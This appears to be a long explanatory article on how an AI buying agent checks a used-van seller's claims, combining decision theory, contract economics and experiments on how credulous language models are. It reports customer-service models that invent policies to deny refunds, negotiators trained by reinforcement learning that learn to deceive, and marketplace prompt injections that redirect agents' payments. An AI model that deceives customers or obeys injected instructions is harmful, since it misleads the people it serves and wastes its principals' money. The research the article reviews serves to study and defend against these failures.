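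At a 45% chance of a failing unit, an agent that couldn't inspect the van would walk away and gain nothing, so the inspection is worth the $810. The formula would give almost $1,900 because it compares inspecting the van with buying it uninspected. Because this inspection misses some faults, the agent should walk away once the chance of a failing unit passes about 64%, rather than the 90% that applies to a perfect inspection.

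In this example, a clean report lowers the probability of a failing unit from 45% to 14%, because nine of the 64 vans that pass still have one. The agent should use the 14% figure for its remaining decisions, such as whether to ask for a warranty.

Inspectors can also reject a sound unit. If they reject 10% of sound units, the caterer loses a $3,000 gain each time, and the threshold above which the inspection pays for itself almost doubles, to about 12%. Asking for proof may also offend an honest seller, which is a further drawback.

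A check that misses most problems can still be excellent value if it is cheap. Suppose a call to the garage costs $5 and exposes only 30% of failing units. The call is worth making whenever the chance of a failing unit is above about 0.3%, so the caterer's agent should call about every van it seriously considers. If the call reveals a problem, the agent also saves the cost of the inspection.

### Which claims to check

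A deal may involve dozens of claims, and the agent may not have the resources to check them all. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied this problem with a firm that knows its own returns and an investor who can learn them only through a costly audit. If the rule for audits is fixed in advance, the best contract has the firm pay a constant amount, with an audit only when returns are too low for that payment. Ordinary debt works much like this, with bankruptcy as the audit. The investor doesn't need to check anything when the firm pays in full, and the firm cannot profit from falsely reporting poor returns because that report triggers the audit.

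This suggests that the caterer's agent should check claims that would benefit the seller and accept those that count against the seller. If the seller's agent volunteers that a door seal leaks, the caterer's agent can lower its offer without paying anyone to confirm the leak. It should still check the compressor, because a seller might admit a small fault to seem honest about a large one.

Townsend also found that random audits can be better than fixed ones. If every report of poor returns triggers an audit, a small share of those audits can usually be skipped at random without making a lie worthwhile, and both sides share the saving. Tax authorities and bank supervisors do something similar when they choose some audits at random.

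Random checks can help even if nobody can punish a liar. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2003) considers a listener who must accept or reject a request that depends on two facts, but can check only one. The speaker wants acceptance regardless of the truth, and the worst consequence of a lie is rejection. In one example, each fact is a number between 0 and 1, and the listener should accept if the two add up to at least 1. A listener who checks one number and ignores the speaker is wrong a quarter of the time. The error rate falls to a sixth if the listener asks the speaker to point to a number of at least two thirds and checks that one.

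In that example, the speaker effectively chooses which fact to check. In other cases, the listener should choose at random. Suppose each fact can take ten values and the request is justified only if the two values differ, as when a lawyer argues that two witnesses contradict each other. A listener who hears both values first and then tosses a coin to choose which to check is wrong in 5% of cases, while any rule that doesn't use chance is wrong in at least 9%. If the caterer's agent has time to verify only the service date or the mileage, it should get both claims in writing before revealing which one it will check.

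Bańka and Chudziak tested random checks in their trading experiment. The approving agent audited 30% of proposals, verifying either all four types of claim or one chosen at random. With the single check, 0.6% of approved trades broke the rules, compared with 1.0% under the full audit, a difference too small to matter. They attribute the single check's result to deterrence. However, the single checks never caught an inconsistency, while proposals failed 26% of the full audits. In an earlier part of the experiment, bad approvals had stayed below 1% even without audits, so the low rate may have had little to do with the threat of a check. The experiment also assumed that every check gave the right answer.

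*Verification Required* (2026) describes MixTalk, a game in which a language model must decide how to spend a limited budget on checking another model's claims. One version has a budget of 3 and claims with different costs. Another has a budget of 4, but its checks are unreliable, though they use little of the budget, and the most useful disclosures have high costs, which gives the sender more reason to leave them out. The hardest version has a budget of 2 and includes decoys that are hardly worth checking. It also includes closely related facts, so a well-chosen check reveals more than one of them. The van's full service history would be a good choice for the same reason, because a garage usually records the mileage at each visit as well as the repairs.

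### Independent sources

A check is independent of the counterpart if the counterpart can influence the result only by changing the fact being checked. A seller can forge an invoice, for example, but cannot make an honest and competent inspector pass a broken compressor.

The caterer's agent can mistake a check that depends on the seller for an independent one. Suppose the seller's agent sends an invoice, a link to a web page for verifying the invoice number, and the phone number of a mechanic who will vouch for the work. The caterer's agent follows the link and calls the number, and both the page and the mechanic support the invoice. But a seller who forged the invoice could also have set up the page and arranged for someone to vouch for the work.

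Suppose the agent assigns a 20% probability to bad faith, and each independent confirmation would halve the odds. If the agent counts three confirmations, the probability falls to 3%, and it skips the inspection. If it recognises that all three come from the seller and counts them as one, the probability is 11%, and it pays for the inspection. Even 11% may be too low if a forger could easily have produced the first confirmation.

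To avoid this, the caterer's agent should find the garage's number in a public directory and ask what work the garage has done on a van with that registration. It should not read out the invoice and ask whether it is correct, because a busy receptionist may simply agree. The caterer's side should also choose and pay the inspector. If the seller insists on sharing the choice, the two sides could pick a name at random from a list of licensed mechanics.

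Two checks may also miss the same fault even when both inspectors are honest. After the imperfect inspection above, a van that passed still had a 14% chance of a failing unit. A second $300 inspection with an independent 80% chance of finding the fault would be worth about $370 more than it cost. But if the second inspector used the same short test on another cool morning, they would probably miss the same faults, and the caterer would have wasted $300. A second opinion from another copy of the same language model may likewise repeat the first copy's mistakes.

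In *BazaarBench*, a simulated second-hand market, a buyer's agent can inspect an item at a meeting, but the inspection returns the quality value stored with the listing. Shipped goods can't be inspected. When the researchers instructed agents to exploit other traders, 33.4% of their agreed sales were completed even though the goods were unavailable or their condition was overstated, compared with 15.4% under ordinary instructions. Both sides had confirmed these sales on the platform, so a record of completed sales is weak evidence that earlier buyers got what they paid for. Some claims are easier to check. If an agent claims to have 200 five-star reviews, a buyer's agent can look at the profile on the platform.

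An agent should also check what its counterpart says about rules. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents that had a business reason to deny customers what they were owed. The researchers first confirmed that each model knew the correct answer. Some models rarely made false claims unless told to, but others made them without being told in several of the eight areas tested, such as airline refunds and debt collection. In five areas, the most common method was to invent a policy. If the customer's agent asks the same model to confirm its policy, it will probably get the same invention again, so it should read the published policy instead.

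In that experiment, the simulated customer could always look up the real policy, but the researchers made it less likely to do so when it trusted the company's agent. A buyer's agent with the same habit would check least when a dishonest agent had gained the most trust. It should instead decide whether to check a claim based on how likely the claim is to be false and how much it could lose by relying on it.

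### Identity and authority

The caterer's agent may also need to check whose agent it is dealing with, and a *digital signature* can help. The sender computes the signature from the message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. If someone changes the bank account number in transit, the signature no longer matches.

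A signature links a message to a key, but something else has to link the key to the seller. A marketplace might do this by checking identity documents before it opens an account. Without such a check, a cheat can create as many keys as it likes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security for AI agents in commerce, warns of *Sybil attacks*, in which one agent takes on many identities to manipulate a reputation system. For example, fifty signed, favorable reviews could all come from one agent with fifty keys.

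Even a genuine agent may lack the authority to sell. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants' websites are for agent purchases, describes *mandate protocols*, which record what a person has authorised. The user-signed document that Anthropic has reportedly explored would serve a similar purpose. A mandate for the van could name the agent, the vehicle and the date the authority ends. It should not include the lowest price the agent may accept, because anyone who saw the mandate would learn that price. The seller can sign the final terms instead.

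*Get In, Decide, Prove* also points out that these protocols sign the transaction but not the decision that led to it. In a case from its pilot, the agent held the only record of the terms displayed when it decided. If the van's seller edited the listing after the sale, the caterer could have a valid receipt for $21,000 but no neutral evidence of what the seller had promised. The caterer's agent should therefore include the description of the cooling unit in the terms that both sides sign.

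| Signed item | What a valid signature shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Message from the seller's agent | The holder of the agent's key sent these words | Whether the words are true |
| Mandate from the seller | The holder of the seller's key gave the agent this authority | Whether the seller owns the van |
| Invoice from the garage | The garage issued it | Whether the unit works today |
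| Payment by the caterer | The caterer's side approved the amount | What the agent had seen when it agreed |

A signature can still discourage a seller from giving a false description, because a signed description is harder to deny later and a court or marketplace can use it as evidence. This works only if the caterer can find the seller and the dispute is worth pursuing.

### Guarantees in place of checks

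If no inspector is free before the deadline, the seller can take on some of the risk instead. Grossman notes that a car's quality may be hard to verify even after the sale, while a breakdown is easy to verify. A warranty against breakdown can therefore replace proof of quality.

Suppose the seller's agent offers to refund $6,000 if the cooling unit breaks down within a month, and that 2% of sound units and 90% of failing ones break down that soon. The warranty would cost an honest seller $120 on average. It would cost a seller with a failing unit $5,400 on average, which is more than the $3,000 it would gain from the deception. A seller who knows the unit is failing would therefore profit from offering the warranty only if it had more than about a 44% chance of avoiding payment. A warranty from a private seller who is about to move abroad may be worth very little for this reason.

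In Grossman's model, the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, and buyers conclude that a seller who offers less than a full warranty is trying to mislead them. A van's chance of a breakdown also depends on the driver, who could wear out a good cooling unit by leaving the doors open on a hot day. An honest seller may reasonably exclude misuse from a warranty, so the caterer's agent should not treat a limited warranty as an admission of a fault.

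In *escrow*, a third party holds the buyer's money and releases it to the seller after an agreed event. If that event is delivery, escrow protects the caterer against a van that never arrives, but not against one with a failing unit. Release should therefore depend on a test of the unit, and the caterer's agent has to wait for that test before confirming. In *BazaarBench*, some agents confirmed transactions without the required evidence. An agent that did so with money in escrow would give up its protection. A seller who proposes an unfamiliar escrow service may again be supplying a third party that isn't independent, so the caterer's agent should look up the service for itself.

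A *deposit* from the seller works differently, because the seller loses it if a check reveals a lie. Bańka and Chudziak give a condition for when this makes lying unprofitable. If an honest report and a false one cost the same to write, it becomes:

chance of detection × (gain from the lie + penalty) ≥ gain from the lie

The seller gains $3,000 by selling the failing van for $21,000, but the inspection catches 80% of failing vans. A $750 deposit, lost if the van fails inspection, is then enough to remove the average profit from lying. An honest seller would lose the deposit only if the inspector wrongly failed a sound van. If that happens 10% of the time, it costs an honest seller $75 on average, so the two sides might agree on a second inspection before anyone loses a deposit.

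With *staged payment*, the buyer holds back part of the price, as the caterer did in the earlier example by keeping $6,000 for a month. This protects the caterer, but a dishonest caterer could invent a fault and keep the money. An escrow service could hold the $6,000 instead, and a mechanic acceptable to both sides could examine the unit if the caterer reported a fault. As in Townsend's contracts, the two sides would pay for an examination only when someone claimed a reason to pay less.

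A *contingent price* depends on how the goods turn out. Suppose the caterer pays $18,000 for the van and another $3,000 if the unit is still working after a month. Assume for simplicity that every sound unit passes this test and every failing unit fails it. The caterer still gains $3,000 on a sound van but now loses only $3,000 on a failing one. At a 45% chance of a failing unit, the caterer gains about $300 on average, even without a prior inspection.

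A seller with a sound van would still receive $21,000 in the end, while a seller with a failing one would receive only $18,000, the least it would accept, and so gain nothing from the deception. The caterer's agent doesn't know the seller's limit, but it can propose the split and see how the seller's agent responds. A seller who is sure of the unit has little to lose by making part of the price depend on it. One who insists on the full amount tonight may be afraid of the test, or may just need the money.

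## Too little suspicion in current models

*Credulity* means believing or relying on a counterpart more than the evidence warrants. An agent that buys a failing van is credulous if it ignored good reason for doubt, but not if the seller forged the records so well that any careful buyer would have paid. In the earlier example, the seller's agent refused every inspection, which raised the probability of bad faith to 38%. If the caterer's agent still estimated it at 3% and bought the van, the caterer would lose $420 on average.

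An experiment on credulity therefore has to establish what the agent could have known, as well as whether someone deceived it. Researchers usually do this by writing the lies themselves or recording what each side knew.

### A liar among several sources

An agent with several sources can look for a liar by comparing their reports. *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic in which four scouts gave an agent reports about routes. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody had warned the agent. Newer models were noticeably better at using contradictions between the reports to rule out the liar.

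Two baselines help judge a listener in this position. Suppose, with invented figures, that three honest scouts each pick the better of two routes 80% of the time, the liar does so only 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. A listener who counts all four reports equally, and tosses a coin when they split two against two, chooses the better route 75% of the time. A listener who knows which scout to ignore chooses it 90% of the time. A vigilant agent should approach 90% as it hears more reports, while a credulous one stays near 75%.

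The listener would not need many disagreements to identify the likely liar. When one scout contradicts the other three, the probability that this scout is the liar rises from 25% to 73%, even if the listener never learns which route was better. If the same scout disagrees with the others again the next time, the probability rises to 96%.

Someone who lies at a fixed rate is easier to catch than a seller who stays honest until the largest sale. The caterer's agent also has only one source on the compressor's condition, at least until it calls the garage, so it can't look for contradictions between sources.

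Sometimes an agent has to judge the content of a report as well. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In some versions, the dissenting source gave impossible statistics. One claimed to know a retention rate of about 75% to within 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400, when the true margin of error would be about 1.7 points.

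When the models reviewed this claim on its own, all six identified the flaw at least 95% of the time, but they hardly used that ability in the thread. Across three subjects, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence to a claim as valid statistics did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one such interval suspicious in its reasoning, then estimated 52% to 55%. The source of that interval had given 49% and the others about 82%, so the model had moved more than four fifths of the way from the others' figure to the suspicious one.

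That is credulity in the strict sense, because the model had noticed the warning and still gave the claim great weight. Not every error in the experiment was credulity. In the marketing version, no model identified the flaw more than 23% of the time even when given the claim alone, so the models may have lacked the knowledge to recognize that the number was impossible.

A dishonest van seller could exploit the same weakness with a test report that gives the cooling unit's temperature to two decimal places. The caterer's agent might notice an impossible reading if asked to audit the report, but miss it while also comparing prices and arranging delivery.

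### Bargaining with a better-informed agent

In a negotiation, the other side has a reason to lie, and one party often knows more than the other. *Used Car Salesbots?* tested language models from several families in such negotiations. A separate model scored each agent's honesty and credulity using instructions that took the agent's role into account. The scoring model always had complete information.

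Game theory predicts that the informed party will capture most of the surplus. If the seller's agent knew that the caterer would pay up to $24,000, it could demand $23,900 and refuse to go lower. The caterer would still be $100 better off than without a deal, so a buyer that cared only about money would accept. The informed party can also delay. A seller in no hurry loses little by waiting, so waiting signals that the buyer will have to offer more.

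Neither strategy requires a lie or a gullible victim, so a bad price is weak evidence of credulity. A good price is not much evidence against it either, which is why the separate credulity score is useful. The caterer's agent might believe everything it hears about the compressor and still bargain the seller down from $21,000 to $19,000. That would be an excellent price for a sound van, but the caterer would lose $4,000 if the unit was failing. A stubborn agent that ignored all the seller's arguments might get the same price without judging any of them.

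However, because the judge has complete information, it may blame the victim for believing a lie that the victim could not have recognised. If a forged invoice would have convinced a careful human buyer, an agent that accepted it was unlucky. To score credulity fairly, the judge has to set aside what it knows and ask what the agent had reason to believe. People find this difficult, and models may too.

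The same study also trained agents by *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, in this case the agent's own gain from bargaining. The training produced deceptive agents in several configurations, as one would expect if lying increases that gain. An agent that happens to exaggerate the quality of its goods, and gets a better price from a buyer who believes it, will exaggerate more often afterwards.

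A trained seller could even close a deal above the buyer's reservation price. It might sell the van for $25,000, which would leave the caterer $1,000 worse off even if the cooling unit is sound. The higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Total gains change only when deception causes a sale that should not happen or prevents one that should. Training for one party's profit can therefore raise that party's score without increasing total gains.

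A failed deal between two agents with private limits does not by itself show that either was too suspicious or too trusting. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when both parties have private information, no bargaining procedure that both are willing to join and that gives neither a reason to lie can in general guarantee every beneficial trade.

An agent may also accept a bad deal without having been deceived. In *Who Should Know What?*, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept loss-making offers in 13 negotiations, although it knew its own value or cost. Eight of these attempts came when the agents had the least information about each other, five when they had coarse information, and none when they had full information. Safeguards blocked all 13. Comparing the offer with its own value or cost would have prevented the error, whatever the counterpart claimed.

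Ordinary software can make that comparison and refuse any payment above the caterer's limit. This check would not help if a false claim had raised the limit. The caterer will pay up to $24,000 only because its agent believes the unit works.

### Friendly talk and reported trust

Friendly conversation can make a model easier to persuade. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (2025), Buyl, Fettach and colleagues had one copy of a model talk to a second copy and try to gain its trust. In some trials, the copies made small talk for three rounds. In others, the researchers inserted a prewritten friendly conversation, or told the second copy in its system prompt that the two had an established relationship.

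The first copy then argued against an answer that the second would normally give. The experiment covered 434 contested questions, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, and 1,225 comparisons between politicians. For each question and model, the researchers kept the argument identical and changed only what came before it.

All the ways of building trust made GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 significantly easier to persuade overall. Without them, the arguments already changed between 36% and 78% of answers to the contested questions, depending on the model. Many of these questions have reasonable arguments on both sides, so a changed answer is not always a mistake. But the small talk had nothing to do with the question and added no evidence, so it gave the models no good reason to find the argument more convincing.

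The style of the small talk made little difference. Instructions to be humorous or empathetic worked about as well as no instructions on how to build rapport. Telling a model only that it was talking to another AI worked much less well than describing a trusting relationship.

These results suggest that friendly conversation can make an agent less suspicious, though in principle the caterer's agent should be able to exchange pleasantries and remain just as careful. If the seller's agent spends three messages praising the caterer's menus before it mentions the recent service, the caterer's agent may find the claim more convincing than it would have at the start. One precaution would be to have another copy of the model assess the claim without seeing the friendly messages.

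Asking the agent how much it trusts its counterpart may not reveal the problem. Buyl and colleagues also gave the models an 18-question trust scale that psychologists use for close relationships, and had them play investment games with budgets from about $10 to $100,000. In these games, one player can give money to another, who receives a multiple of it and decides how much to return.

The three measures gave different results. GPT-4o reported trusting its partner much more after friendly talk, but its investments barely changed. DeepSeek's questionnaire answers hardly changed, yet friendly talk made it especially easy to persuade. When the sums were large, it invested less after some of the trust-building. Combining small talk with a trusting system prompt increased persuasion the most but was the least effective way to increase investment.

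Across all the ways of building trust, the correlations between different kinds of trust measure ranged from weak to strongly negative. A method that made a model say it trusted its partner more could therefore barely change its behavior, or make it act less trusting. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire answers mainly reflect *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The partner itself asked the questions, and a sycophantic model is unlikely to answer that the partner is undependable.

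The experiment used older models, and none of them risked real money. Changing an opinion about the moon also has no consequences, while an agent that changes its opinion about a compressor can lose thousands of dollars. Still, the developer of a buying agent should not rely on the agent's answer to "Do you trust this seller?" The developer can learn more by sending the agent the same false claim with and without friendly talk and comparing how often it pays.

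### Manipulative sellers in simulated markets

In a market, an agent chooses between sellers as well as between claims. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors. The businesses' agents answered questions and proposed orders. An order satisfied the customer only if it included every item and feature the customer required, such as outdoor seating.

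The researchers then let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, including false awards, invented customer reviews and warnings of food poisoning at nearby rivals. They also tried two prompt injections. The milder one was disguised as a system instruction to choose the business, while the stronger one described a fake emergency and instructed agents not to contact competitors.

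Claude Sonnet 4.5 was virtually unaffected by any of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, although the stronger injection somewhat affected Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Prompt injections often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business, and false awards and reviews also worked on the two small models.

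This is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems. A model that ignored every award would resist false ones just as well as a model that could tell the difference, but it would be unfair to a restaurant that had earned one. The manipulative text was also crude. It announced an emergency system override in a restaurant listing, which few competent cheats would do, and a fixed description could not adapt to difficult questions from a customer's agent.

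All the models also strongly preferred the first proposal they received, which a cheat could exploit without writing anything false. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o accepted the first proposal every time in certain conditions. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference for it in one market, but still chose it 60% of the time and the third proposal only 13%. Resisting every false claim does little for an agent that pays before it hears a better offer. For example, a dishonest van seller with a fast agent might close the deal while honest sellers were still looking for their service records.

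*Agent Bazaar* (2026) reports a newer and harder test, with used cars instead of restaurants. Twelve sellers dealt with twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest principal controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. The buyers saw a sample of the listings, decided whether to bid and rated the sellers after each purchase.

When three of the twelve sellers were deceptive, they took less than 5% of the revenue, whichever of the three frontier models acted for the buyers. When nine were deceptive, they took 10% to 17%. Both figures are well below the proportion of sellers that were deceptive, so the buyers evidently avoided most of them.

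However, the buyers did not use the ratings systematically, even though honest sellers kept almost perfect reputations while those of deceptive sellers fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. A *harness* (the software and instructions around a model) called the Skeptical Guardian brought the buyers from deep losses to near break-even. Like the models in the message thread, the buyers had the evidence to make better decisions.

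The two markets are too different for the second to count as a replication of the first. *Agent Bazaar* is closer to the van problem, because the deception is about the quality of the goods and the buyer discovers it only after paying. It used only three runs for each combination of settings, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

### Why models believe too much

The training that makes models helpful is one likely cause of their lack of suspicion. Developers reward answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them and sound expert. Pradhan and Goley point out that human judges find research more impressive when it contains meaningless equations. A model trained on such judgments may learn to value the appearance of rigour more than rigour itself.

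They found some support for this inside two open-weight models. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect whether a claim's statistics were possible. When the claim appeared alone, probes trained on one subject could usually separate possible from impossible statistics in another, with an average score of about 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. When the claim appeared among four sources, the score fell to between 0.52 and 0.56. The signal for whether the source described its methods in a proper analytical style remained strong. The training that turns these models into assistants reinforced their reliance on style but did not teach them to check the numbers.

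A second possible cause is that models encounter few liars in training. In most training tasks, the user wants help and the documents are genuine. A model that trusts its documents finishes these tasks sooner than one that checks everything, so training may reward trust even if nobody intended it to. This is plausible, but none of these experiments varied how many liars a model had encountered. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same negotiations, one with only honest counterparts and the other with a known share of cheats, and then compare how well each copy distinguishes cheats from honest counterparts.

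Bargaining practice might give models the experience with liars that they lack, but the deceptive agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* show the danger that models also learn to lie. If both sides learn by maximising their own profit, a buyer may become harder to fool while the seller becomes a better liar. Developers would probably have to reward scepticism and honesty separately to avoid getting an agent that is less credulous but also less honest.

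Telling a model to be more sceptical is easier, but the results are disappointing. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond when a user disputes their answer. The model had answered half the questions correctly, so the user was wrong about those and right about the rest. A vigilant model should give way only when the user is right.

One instruction told the models to treat a user's unsupported claim as a reason to re-check their answer, and to change it only for an argument or fact that survived the check. When the user claimed expertise, this cut the rate at which Llama 3.3 70B abandoned correct answers from 97% to 11%, but it also cut the rate at which Llama corrected wrong answers from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also became more reluctant to change its answer for any user, but no better at telling good corrections from bad. In signal detection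 theory, this means the instruction mainly raised the criterion, which here is the threshold for accepting a correction.

Pradhan and Goley tried something similar with a checklist that named the exact statistical flaws to look for. They concluded that it produced blanket scepticism, because every model that gave less weight to impossible statistics also gave less weight to valid ones. That seems slightly too harsh, since the checklist helped GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5 tell the two kinds apart. On a scale where 1 means following the source completely, GPT-5.4 reduced the weight of impossible statistics by 0.22 and of valid ones by 0.04, while Opus 4.5 reduced them by 0.39 and 0.18. But whoever wrote the checklist had to know the flaws in advance, and a buyer rarely knows which lie to expect.

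### Whether greater capability cures credulity

There is good evidence that more capable models are less gullible. Newer models were better at finding the lying scout, and the stronger models in Magentic Marketplace mostly resisted manipulation that took all of the weaker models' payments. Basta and colleagues found a similar gap across seven models. Their sensitivity measure, *d′*, is higher when a model gives way more readily to a user who is right than to one who is wrong.

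| Model | Abandoned a correct answer under pressure | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | At most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3, three sizes | 53% to 81% | Below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% | Below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% to 100% | Too extreme to estimate |

Forceful wording made the GPT-6 models slightly less likely to give way to the user. But they gave way more readily when the user cited a textbook, which they could not consult, and so did DeepSeek and the two larger Ministral models. The textbook was real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model that recognised real textbooks could have used the citation as evidence. Instead, the citation made DeepSeek and all three Ministral models worse at telling correction from manipulation.

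Size alone does not explain the results. Llama has 70 billion parameters but abandoned correct answers more often than a Ministral model with 3 billion. The users in this test were also the agent's principals, or at least the people it was meant to serve. A model has more reason to defer to them than to a seller's agent, so it might be less credulous toward that agent.

More capable models also adjust better to a partner's record. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), agents played a cooperative game in which checking a teammate's work used up a coin. The four stronger models checked about 60% to 85% less when one teammate had always been right, and more again when it began to fail. Two smaller models adjusted little or not at all. The teammate followed a script, the puzzles were simple arithmetic and nobody had a reason to cheat, so the game tested whether models could learn how reliable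 a partner was rather than whether they could resist deception.

Buyl and colleagues cite an experiment by Pedro Curvo on games with hidden traitors, in which larger models were better at deceiving others but also more vulnerable to deception. This may be because larger models follow good arguments more closely, including dishonest ones. Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulative restaurant descriptions almost perfectly, but accepted statistics that it had called suspicious. How easily a model is deceived seems to depend heavily on the form of the lie and what else the model is doing at the time.

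Strong models have also been too trusting in long simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, and some suppliers try to exploit it. Futurism reports that GPT-5.1 did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 mostly because it had "too much trust in its environment and its suppliers". In one case, it paid a supplier before receiving an order specification.

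Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Opus 4.8 as better aligned than its predecessors but worse at running the business. Andon Labs found that it took part in price-fixing less often, and Anthropic's system card for the model lists weak robustness against adversarial agents among its failings in the test. A model can be honest without being credulous, but a developer who trains a model to be more honest and cooperative should check that it hasn't also started to expect honesty and cooperation from everyone else.

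Firm rules may protect an agent that is easy to persuade. Basta and colleagues also tested the models as customer support agents, which could change an account's email address only after the system confirmed the user's identity. In 960 conversations each, five of the seven models never changed an address, or claimed to have changed one, without that confirmation. One of the five was Llama, which had abandoned nearly every correct answer under pressure. The smallest Ministral model broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, and in 45 of those 58 the user had claimed some kind of authority.

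The rule worked because it depended on a report that the user could not write. The caterer could also forbid its agent to release the money until an inspector chosen by the caterer had sent a report. The seller's agent might still persuade the caterer's agent that the van was in perfect condition, but if the caterer's agent followed the rule, it would not pay before the report arrived.

Capability is a less dependable protection for buyers because a seller with a failing van can use the same new model as the caterer, and may give it more reason to lie. If both sides improve together, buyers' agents may catch more of the crude lies in current experiments while the share of deceptions that succeed in real markets stays the same. An agent that relies on an older or cheaper model would then be in the worst position, and its principal might not notice, just as the participants in Project Deal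 did not.

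## The cost of distrusting an honest counterpart

An agent is *over-suspicious* if it distrusts a counterpart more than the evidence warrants, or takes precautions that do more harm than they prevent. This hurts both its own principal and the honest counterpart. Good deals fall through, both sides spend time and money on checks, the counterpart may take offence and retaliate, and the agent may never find out that it was wrong. Well-founded suspicion has some of these drawbacks too, since even sensible inspections mostly find nothing.

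### Deals lost

If the caterer's agent walks away from an honest seller, the caterer and the seller each miss a gain of $3,000. The thresholds calculated earlier exclude the seller's loss because the agent works for the caterer. Without an inspection, the agent should walk away once the chance of a failing unit exceeds one third.

A marketplace operator might prefer a different threshold. If the operator cares equally about buyers and honest sellers, and not at all about a cheat's profit, a sound sale is worth $6,000 and a bad one costs $6,000. Buying without inspection is then worthwhile as long as the chance of a failing unit is below 50%. At 40%, ten caterers who walk away save $6,000 in total on average, while the six honest sellers they turn down lose $18,000. The agents are right to refuse, but their refusals do more harm than good overall, so marketplaces have a reason to make inspections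 cheap.

Some mutually beneficial deals fail even when neither side distrusts the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved this for parties who agree about the goods and keep only their reservation prices private. Suppose the caterer's and the seller's reservation prices are each equally likely to be anywhere from $15,000 to $27,000. Each side writes down a price without seeing the other's. If the caterer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint.

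Neither side will write down its true limit, because a small exaggeration improves the price. In the standard solution, a caterer who would pay $24,000 writes $22,000, and a seller who would accept $18,000 writes $20,000, so they trade at $21,000. But a caterer who would pay only $20,000 writes about $19,300, which is below the seller's $20,000. They don't trade, and they lose the $2,000 surplus between their true limits.

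In this solution, the two sides trade only if the surplus is at least $3,000. They miss 44% of the beneficial deals but only 16% of the total gain, because the missed deals are the small ones. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that under these assumptions no voluntary procedure does better on average without an outside subsidy.

Suspicion adds to this loss. Suppose every seller is honest, but the caterer's agent believes that a third of the vans have a failing unit. It then values a $24,000 van at $21,000 and can reach a deal only with the quarter of sellers whose limit is $18,000 or less. If it had valued the van correctly, it could have reached a deal with half of them. The additional deals it misses would each have produced a surplus of $3,000 to $6,000, which is large enough that private information alone would not have prevented them.

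More capable agents will probably not remove the loss from private information. In *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, Aldridge (2026) traces trading rules from human auctions to markets of AI agents and concludes that the impossibility results still hold, but the resulting losses shift elsewhere. An agent can, however, avoid the loss from over-suspicion by estimating its counterpart's honesty more accurately.

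### Time and money spent on checks

In a market where 2% of vans have a failing unit, an agent that inspected every van would spend $15,000 on 50 inspections to avoid one loss of $6,000. The 49 honest sellers would also have to wait for the inspector, and those with other buyers might sell to a buyer who asks for fewer checks.

Waiting for an inspection can cost more than the inspection. Suppose there is a 10% chance each day that another buyer takes a sound van. Waiting two days for an inspector then costs the caterer about $570 on average, nearly twice the inspector's fee. Sound vans at a fair price probably also sell faster than doubtful ones, so the deals the caterer loses by waiting are mostly good ones.

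Checks can also use up the principal's time. If the caterer's agent looks at 15 vans, finds 20 unverified claims about each, and asks the caterer about every one, the caterer will need 25 hours to answer at five minutes per question. Buying the van without an agent would be quicker. Long before the last question, the caterer would probably start approving everything without reading it, and would miss a question that mattered.

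### Offence and retaliation

An honest person may give less when someone takes precautions against them. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired a giver, who had 120 points, with a receiver, who had none. Each point the giver passed on became two for the receiver, and both players exchanged their points for money at the end. Before the transfer, the receiver could let the giver choose freely or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment.

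| Minimum the receiver could impose | Average gift when the giver was free | Average gift under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

The two lower minimums reduced the average gift. Purely selfish givers would have given nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so any minimum should have helped the receiver. Most givers who responded badly to the minimum said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. The highest minimum did help the receiver, because the amount it guaranteed was larger than the loss in voluntary giving.

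Later evidence suggests a smaller effect. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the two lower versions four times with 476 participants. They also found hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum.

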